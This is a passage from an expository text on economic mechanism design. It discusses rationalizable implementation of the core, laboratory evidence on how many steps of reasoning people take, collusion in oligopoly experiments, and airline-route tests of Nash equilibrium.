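In state 1, player 2 can justify each of the first three columns by expecting the row where that column leads to B. Player 1 can justify each of the first three rows by expecting a column where that row leads to A. The fourth row and the fourth column are best responses to each other. Every strategy is therefore rationalizable, and all four outcomes can occur.

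In state 2, player 2 no longer hopes for B, and c4 is strictly better than every other column whatever player 1 does. Player 1 knows this and chooses r4, which leads to D. Only the hope of getting B kept A and C possible, so a reversal against B removes all three.

Even in state 1, the mechanism's only Nash equilibrium is r4 with c4. Player 2 prefers c3 to c4 only if she thinks r1 has probability at least 2/3, but r1 is never player 1's best response to c3, or to any mixture of c3 and c4. The same holds for c1 and c2.

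This rule is convenient for the argument but odd as a goal. Both players like D best in both states, so in state 1 the designer accepts outcomes that both consider worse than D. The example proves that the uniform condition is strictly weaker, but it gives no reason to want the extra rules that condition allows.

### What might happen and what will happen

Under Nash equilibrium, a designer who wants to implement a set of outcomes needs a separate equilibrium for each one, in which all the players expect that outcome. Rationalizable strategies only have to produce all the outcomes in the set between them, and no player has to expect the outcome that occurs. Kunimoto and Serrano (2020), in *Rationalizable Incentives*, describe this as identifying what might happen instead of what will happen.

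In their general mechanism for three or more players, each player reports the state, recommends an outcome from the set for that state, and votes for a king. She also names a whole number and writes an objection, which serve the same purpose as in the executor's mechanism. If everyone reports the same state and names 1, the king's recommendation takes effect. The votes are added up so that the result depends on everybody's vote.

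Suppose the seller and the two buyers use these rules, and the second buyer values the object at 80. The seller may be certain that the first buyer will be king and has recommended a price of 100. The first buyer may be certain that the second buyer will be king and has recommended 80. Neither has reason to change their message, because each already expects the core price that is best for them. Every price from 80 to 100 is therefore possible.

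### Does the theorem cover the core?

Kunimoto and Serrano prove that this mechanism works if there are at least three players and the rule is uniformly monotonic and meets three further conditions. They mention the core as an example of a rule that satisfies Maskin monotonicity, so the core is also uniformly monotonic. We can check the remaining conditions in the market for the object if prices are in whole cents.

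The rule must select at least one outcome in every state, so a designer has to leave out states where the core is empty. The core of the market is never empty, but it was empty for the three voters who could sell their votes.

The *strong no-worst-alternative* condition requires that, in every state, each player has some outcome that is worse for her than everything in the set. The second buyer gets nothing in the core, so some outcome must leave her worse off than getting nothing. The condition therefore holds if the designer can impose fines, and fails if no player can end up worse off than by not taking part.

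*Minimal conflict of interests* requires that the players never all agree on which outcome in a set is best, unless the set has only one outcome. The condition normally holds because the seller wants the highest price and the buyer of the object wants the lowest. It can fail if there are ties. If both buyers value the object at 80, either may get it for 80. Under the preferences of a state where the first buyer's value is 100, he would prefer to be the one who gets it, and the seller and the second buyer would be indifferent, so that outcome is a best one for all three.

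*Responsiveness* requires that no state's set contains another's, and the core often violates this. If only the second buyer's value is uncertain, the core prices are 80 to 100 when it is 80 and 90 to 100 when it is 90, so the first set contains the second. When her value is 80, a false report of 90 leads to a price that is still in the core, and nobody has a reason to object to it. Both reports may then be rationalizable, and if the agents' reports don't match, as in the executor's problem, the outcome may be outside the core.

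The condition does hold if the first buyer's value also changes. If the buyers' values are either 100 and 80 or 110 and 90, the core prices are 80 to 100 in the first state and 90 to 110 in the second, so neither set contains the other. The theorem then applies if fines are allowed.

Dropping the equilibrium assumption does not in principle rule out implementing the core, because the core always passes the necessary test as long as coalitions can reach the same physical outcomes in every state. If the core's members conflict, fines are possible and no core contains another, a designer can implement the whole core in rationalizable strategies. If one core contains another, the theorem does not establish whether the core can be implemented. Responsiveness is not necessary for implementation, since the rule with four outcomes violates it but can still be implemented.

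### What the core loses

In an equilibrium at a price of 90, the seller expects to gain 50 and the first buyer 10, which add up to the 60 the trade is worth. In the king mechanism, the seller may expect to gain 60 and the first buyer 20. These add up to 80, so at least one of the two traders will gain less than expected.

The price they end up with is in the core, so no coalition can do better by leaving. But given the others' votes, the seller could have made himself king and set a price of 100, and the first buyer could have done the same and set 80. So whatever the price, at least one of them wishes he had voted differently, which cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium. If the parties can reopen the deal, even a core price may not last when they accepted it because of mistaken hopes.

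Players also accept the price for different reasons in the two mechanisms. In the broker's market, player 2 accepts her price because she has worked out that no group she could buy would leave her with more. In the king mechanism, the threat of a coalition leaving only affects which outcomes the designer lists as core outcomes. The players accept because they are optimistic, and the same rules would deliver other sets of outcomes that have nothing to do with coalitions. The mechanism also relies on players choosing their messages separately, although the core is about what groups can do together.

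The number game may also be hard to use in practice. In *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, Serrano (2020) suggests trying simple bargaining rules in trade or environmental negotiations, but thinks it would be much harder to persuade countries to play integer games like this one. For convex games without externalities, the broker's market is simpler, and players need not coordinate their expectations as long as they all expect one another to be rational at every step.

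## What experiments and airline markets show

The broker's market works only if each player expects the others to be rational at every later step, and several of the worths calculated earlier depend on similar expectations. Researchers can count how many steps people take in laboratory experiments, and use data from real markets to measure how close firms come to a Nash equilibrium.

### How many steps people take

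Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, studied games in which four players form a ring. Each player chooses among three actions, and her earnings depend on her own choice and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has a strictly dominant action, so she can choose it without predicting what anyone else will do. Player 3 can find her best action if she expects player 4 to be rational. Player 2 must expect player 3 to reason this way, and player 1 needs one more step of reasoning.

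Each of 116 subjects played all four positions in two versions of the ring, with randomly chosen partners, and learned the results only at the end. Only player 4's payoffs differed between the versions, which made a different action dominant for that player. A subject who thinks only about her own payoffs therefore changes her choice only in position 4. A subject who reasons one step further also changes it in position 3, with two steps in position 2, and with three steps in position 1.

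| Steps of reasoning | Subjects who took this many | Subjects who took at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 116 |
| 1 | 27 | 109 |
| 2 | 31 | 82 |
| 3 | 25 | 51 |
| 4 or more | 26 | 26 |

These counts come from Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"*. The choices of 79 subjects matched one of the predicted patterns exactly, and Kneeland classified another 30 by allowing for errors.

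Nearly all subjects were rational, and Chan's games with dominant plans require nothing more. But only 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% also believed that others held that belief, and 22% held beliefs one level higher still.

A prediction that needs many rounds of deletion may be nearly right after a few. In the earlier market with three price-setting firms, two rounds leave prices between 7.50 and 8.25, so a separate firm earns between 61.9 and 65, close to its worth of 64. But all three firms have to reason that far, and the chance that three people picked at random from Kneeland's subjects would all do so is only about 35%.

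Other predictions require more steps of reasoning than most people seem to take. In the earlier three-firm quantity market with slightly rising costs, each firm produces about 2.9 in equilibrium, but after four rounds of deletion a firm may still produce anything from about 0.5 to 5.5. The worth that theory assigns to a separate firm there depends on dozens more rounds.

### Inability or doubt

People may stop reasoning early because they cannot go further or because they doubt that others do. So even a firm that can reason ten steps ahead may choose an output that the theory rules out if it doubts its rivals' reasoning.

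Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, removed the doubt by telling subjects that their opponents were fully rational computers. In a second treatment, subjects played against choices that people had made earlier. Subjects reasoned more deeply and chose equilibrium strategies more often against the computers.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether depth of reasoning is a stable trait by having subjects play both ring games and two-player guessing games. Against computers, about 38% of subjects showed the same depth in both, only 6 percentage points more than chance would produce. The ranking of subjects was more stable. Two randomly chosen subjects kept their order across the games more than three times as often as they swapped it.

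*Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* finds that for at least 60% of subjects, limited ability does not explain the departures from common belief in rationality. But an experiment by Jin, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that ability did limit about half of those who took two or three steps of reasoning. Under either result, doubt about other people's rationality could still explain many of the departures.

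Kneeland's shares also may not carry over to other games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) compared the same people's play in several games and argued that the choice of game can distort the measured depth of reasoning. According to Chen and colleagues, this group found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's measured depth in ring games and in a guessing contest.

### Mechanisms that need many rounds

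In 1992 Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima proposed a mechanism that can lead players to almost any outcome by repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. Critics doubted that people would follow the reasoning to the end. *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (Sefton and Yavaş, 1996) tested the mechanism on the critics' example.

In that game, two players each choose red or blue. They get 480 points each if both choose red, 240 each if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. Without the mechanism, subjects chose red 22 times out of 24. The mechanism is supposed to make them choose blue.

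It does so by cutting the game into pieces, say eight. Each player submits all eight choices at once, and in each piece two reds now pay 60 each and two blues pay 30 each. The player whose first red comes in the earlier piece pays a fine of 90, and both pay it if their first reds come in the same piece. Choosing red in the first piece can gain a player at most 60, which is less than the fine, so a rational player starts with blue. If both know this, neither chooses red before the second piece, and the same argument applies there. After eight rounds of deletion, the only remaining strategy is to choose blue in every piece.

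Ninety students at Pennsylvania State University played in three groups, with 4, 8 or 12 pieces. Each student played 14 paid rounds, always against a new opponent. With 8 or 12 pieces, at least 95% of the submitted sequences contained some blue, so nearly everyone took the first step. But most students switched to red after three or four blues. In the last seven rounds, only one decision in thirty was all blue.

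With four pieces, each matching pair of reds pays 120, so the fine is too small to rule out any strategy. A player's best response is to copy the other's sequence, so every sequence is rationalizable. Yet in the last round of this session, 29 of the 30 subjects chose blue for every piece. Sefton and Yavaş conclude that people reason for about four steps however long the game is, which is enough to cover four pieces. This explanation is incomplete, because with four pieces there are no dominated strategies for those steps to delete.

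A second experiment, with another ninety students, used a game more like the stag hunt, in which blue was better for both players but riskier. The mechanism therefore encouraged an outcome that both players already preferred. Even so, subjects chose blue throughout in only 38% of cases with 12 pieces, and with 8 pieces nobody did so by the final round.

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, repeated the test with 174 students, ten pieces and smaller payoffs. Half used a sequential version of the mechanism, in which players take turns and see each other's choices. Some theorists had expected this version to be easier to understand.

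| | Choices made at once | Players take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome, first paid round | 0 of 43 games | 3 of 44 games |
| Predicted outcome, last round | 30% | 18% |
| Predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Strategies that were not strictly dominated | 95% | 98% |

Play moved towards the prediction with experience, so people can learn some of the steps they do not work out in advance. Taking turns did not help, which is a reason for caution about mechanisms that rely on reasoning backwards from the last move, such as the broker's market. With three players, though, that market involves far fewer moves than the twenty here. The mechanism in which siblings have a slight preference for honesty needs only two rounds of deletion, which most of Kneeland's subjects managed.

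The subjects in these experiments played as individuals, and a pair acting as a coalition would have defeated the mechanism. With eight pieces in the first experiment, two players who both chose red throughout would have 780 points between them after paying both fines, compared with 480 if they both followed the theory. Even without an agreement, two players who each stop reasoning after three steps and then switch to red get 300 each, compared with 240 each for two perfect reasoners.

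### Markets with two, three and four firms

Quantity competition offers a sharper comparison between the two assumptions, which agree for two firms with constant costs but not for three or more.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same conditions. Two-firm markets showed some collusion, with output below the Nash level. Three-firm markets tended to produce at the Nash level. Markets with four or five firms never colluded. They typically produced at or above the Nash level, and some came close to the perfectly competitive level.

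Play departed from Nash equilibrium in the two-firm markets, even though common knowledge of rationality is enough to predict it there. With three firms, play came close to Nash equilibrium, although common knowledge of rationality excludes little. The two-firm departure probably occurred because subjects in such experiments usually meet the same rivals many times, and a pair can sustain restraint that would be irrational in a single meeting. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 periods. Their two-firm markets became collusive, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently, and average output with four firms always stayed above the Nash quantity.

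Later work mostly agrees that collusion is more common when there are fewer firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* summarizes several studies in which collusion became more common as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. The difference between two and three firms is less certain, and in one of these studies it was not significant when the subjects were managers.

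The paper's own experiments also included markets where a firm's profit depended on its rivals' average output instead of their total. The average fluctuates less when there are many rivals, so a very high or very low output is rarely the best choice. Play in these markets was steadier in larger groups, but this was not true in ordinary quantity markets, where the total matters. Börgers and Janssen drew a similar distinction between markets where the number of customers grows with the number of firms and markets where it does not.

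These results bear on coalitions more directly than the reasoning experiments do. If firms have equal and constant costs, a cartel behaves like one firm, so a cartel of two firms facing one outsider plays the same game as two single firms. In the earlier example, where the price is 12 minus total output, merging cut the pair's Nash profit from 18 to 16. Colluding with the outsider could raise the merged pair's profit, but an equal split of the monopoly profit of 36 would give the pair only 18, the same as before the merger.

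Experiments give less support to the Nash prediction when a merger reduces four firms to three. In equilibrium, four firms produce 2.4 each, and two of them earn about 11.5 together. After merging they earn 9, so the merger appears to lose money. But if each of the four had been producing more than about 2.56, only 7% above the Nash output, the two would have earned less than 9 and the merger would be profitable. Four-firm markets in the laboratory often produce more than the Nash quantity, so Nash worths may understate what such firms gain by merging.

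This comparison treats the merged firm as a single decision-maker, like a laboratory subject. The members of a real cartel also have to reach an agreement and keep to it. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players have no contract and cooperation depends on what each expects the other's whole plan to be. They recorded both these beliefs and the chosen strategies, and found that people with higher cognitive ability or more experience reason at a higher level about such plans.

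Every table of worths rests on the assumption that people who can bind themselves to a plan will choose the one with the highest joint payoff. These experiments do not test that assumption, because none of them lets players sign an enforceable contract.

### How rationalizability becomes a number

Airline data come from companies that actually merge, but economists can't observe what an airline believes about its rivals. Instead, they estimate whether common knowledge of rationality would lead the airlines on a route to equilibrium, then check whether the number of passengers the airlines carry is close to the number predicted by Nash equilibrium.

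The method uses Desgranges and Gauthier's condition that the sum of *b*/(1 + *b*) over all firms must be less than 1. On an airline route, *b* is how many fewer passengers an airline would carry if its rivals carried one more. When the condition holds, no other outcome is rationalizable, at least near the equilibrium. Belova, Gagnepain and Gauthier (2020), in *An assessment of Nash equilibria in the airline industry*, call the sum of *b*/(1 + *b*) the stability index.

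They estimated the index for 301 US routes by quarter from 2003 to 2016, a total of 7,422 observations. They used ticket data to estimate how the number of passengers on a route responds to the fare, and the airlines' financial reports to estimate how costs rise with traffic on each type of aircraft. From these estimates they calculated *b* for every airline and the number of passengers each would carry in a Nash equilibrium. An airline with the average *b*, about 0.3, adds 0.23 to the index, so a route with four such airlines would be just below the limit of 1 and a route with five would be above it.

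The index exceeded 1 in only 9% of the observations. When it was 10% higher on a given route, the gap between actual and Nash traffic was about 7% larger. A large gap two or three quarters earlier tended to reduce the current gap, as one would expect if airlines learn from their mistakes.

The gap grows smoothly with the index, without the sharp change at 1 that the theory predicts, and is well above zero even on routes where equilibrium should be easy to reach. Belova and colleagues suggest that the data leave out some competitors, such as indirect flights or trains, which lowers the true limit. They estimate an average limit of about 0.8 and conclude that nearly a third of the routes could fail to reach equilibrium.

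The correlation has other possible explanations. The index and the Nash traffic both depend on the same estimates of cost and demand, so an error in those estimates could increase both the index and the apparent gap. The gap also does not show why an airline departs from Nash traffic. The airline may have misjudged its rivals, or it may be colluding with them, as subjects in two-firm markets often do.

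American entered the route between New York and Tampa at the start of 2012, which raised the number of airlines from four to five, and the index rose from 0.97 to 1.06. The model's equilibrium fare was then $321, but the actual fare was $306, mainly because JetBlue and United carried many more passengers than the model predicted. If the airlines were in equilibrium before American entered, consumers gained about $34 per passenger. An analyst who assumed equilibrium afterwards as well would have predicted a gain of $19.50. A competition authority that relies on Nash equilibrium to judge a merger or an entry can therefore be wrong by a wide margin, although one route is not enough to tell how often this happens.

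### A larger market and a more concentrated one

Gagnepain and Gauthier (2021), in *Strategic uncertainty and market size*, looked for a market change unrelated to the airlines' expectations. The Wright amendment, a US law, had long confined flights from Love Field in Dallas to nearby states to protect the larger Dallas/Fort Worth airport. Its full repeal in 2014 allowed long non-stop flights from Love Field. Airlines flying long routes from Dallas/Fort Worth then had to predict the behavior of new rivals, while little changed on short routes.

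The researchers compared the two groups of routes before and after the repeal, using 2,167 observations, each covering one airline on one route in one quarter. Their squared measure of the gap between actual and Nash traffic roughly doubled on the long routes relative to the short ones. The stability index also rose on the long routes, by 20 to 30%. The earlier partial repeal, which allowed only flights with a stop, had no significant effect.

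This is better evidence than a correlation across routes, but the model calculates Nash traffic from flights at Dallas/Fort Worth alone, leaving out the new competitors at Love Field. After the repeal, the calculated equilibrium may therefore have moved further from the true one even if the airlines predicted one another perfectly. Gagnepain and Gauthier also acknowledge that they treat each route as a separate market in which airlines choose quantities once per quarter, although routes are connected in networks and airlines adjust fares over time.

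The airline illustration in Desgranges and Gauthier comes closest to a test of the effects of mergers. Their theory implies that concentrated ownership makes outcomes more predictable, so traffic should fluctuate less. In the data, a shift of 1% of the market from a small airline to a larger one is associated with a 1.3% fall in volatility, measured by how much each airline's passenger numbers vary. This fits the theory, but an airline's traffic also varies with the seasons, fuel prices and demand, and steadier traffic does not prove that the airlines have reached the equilibrium.
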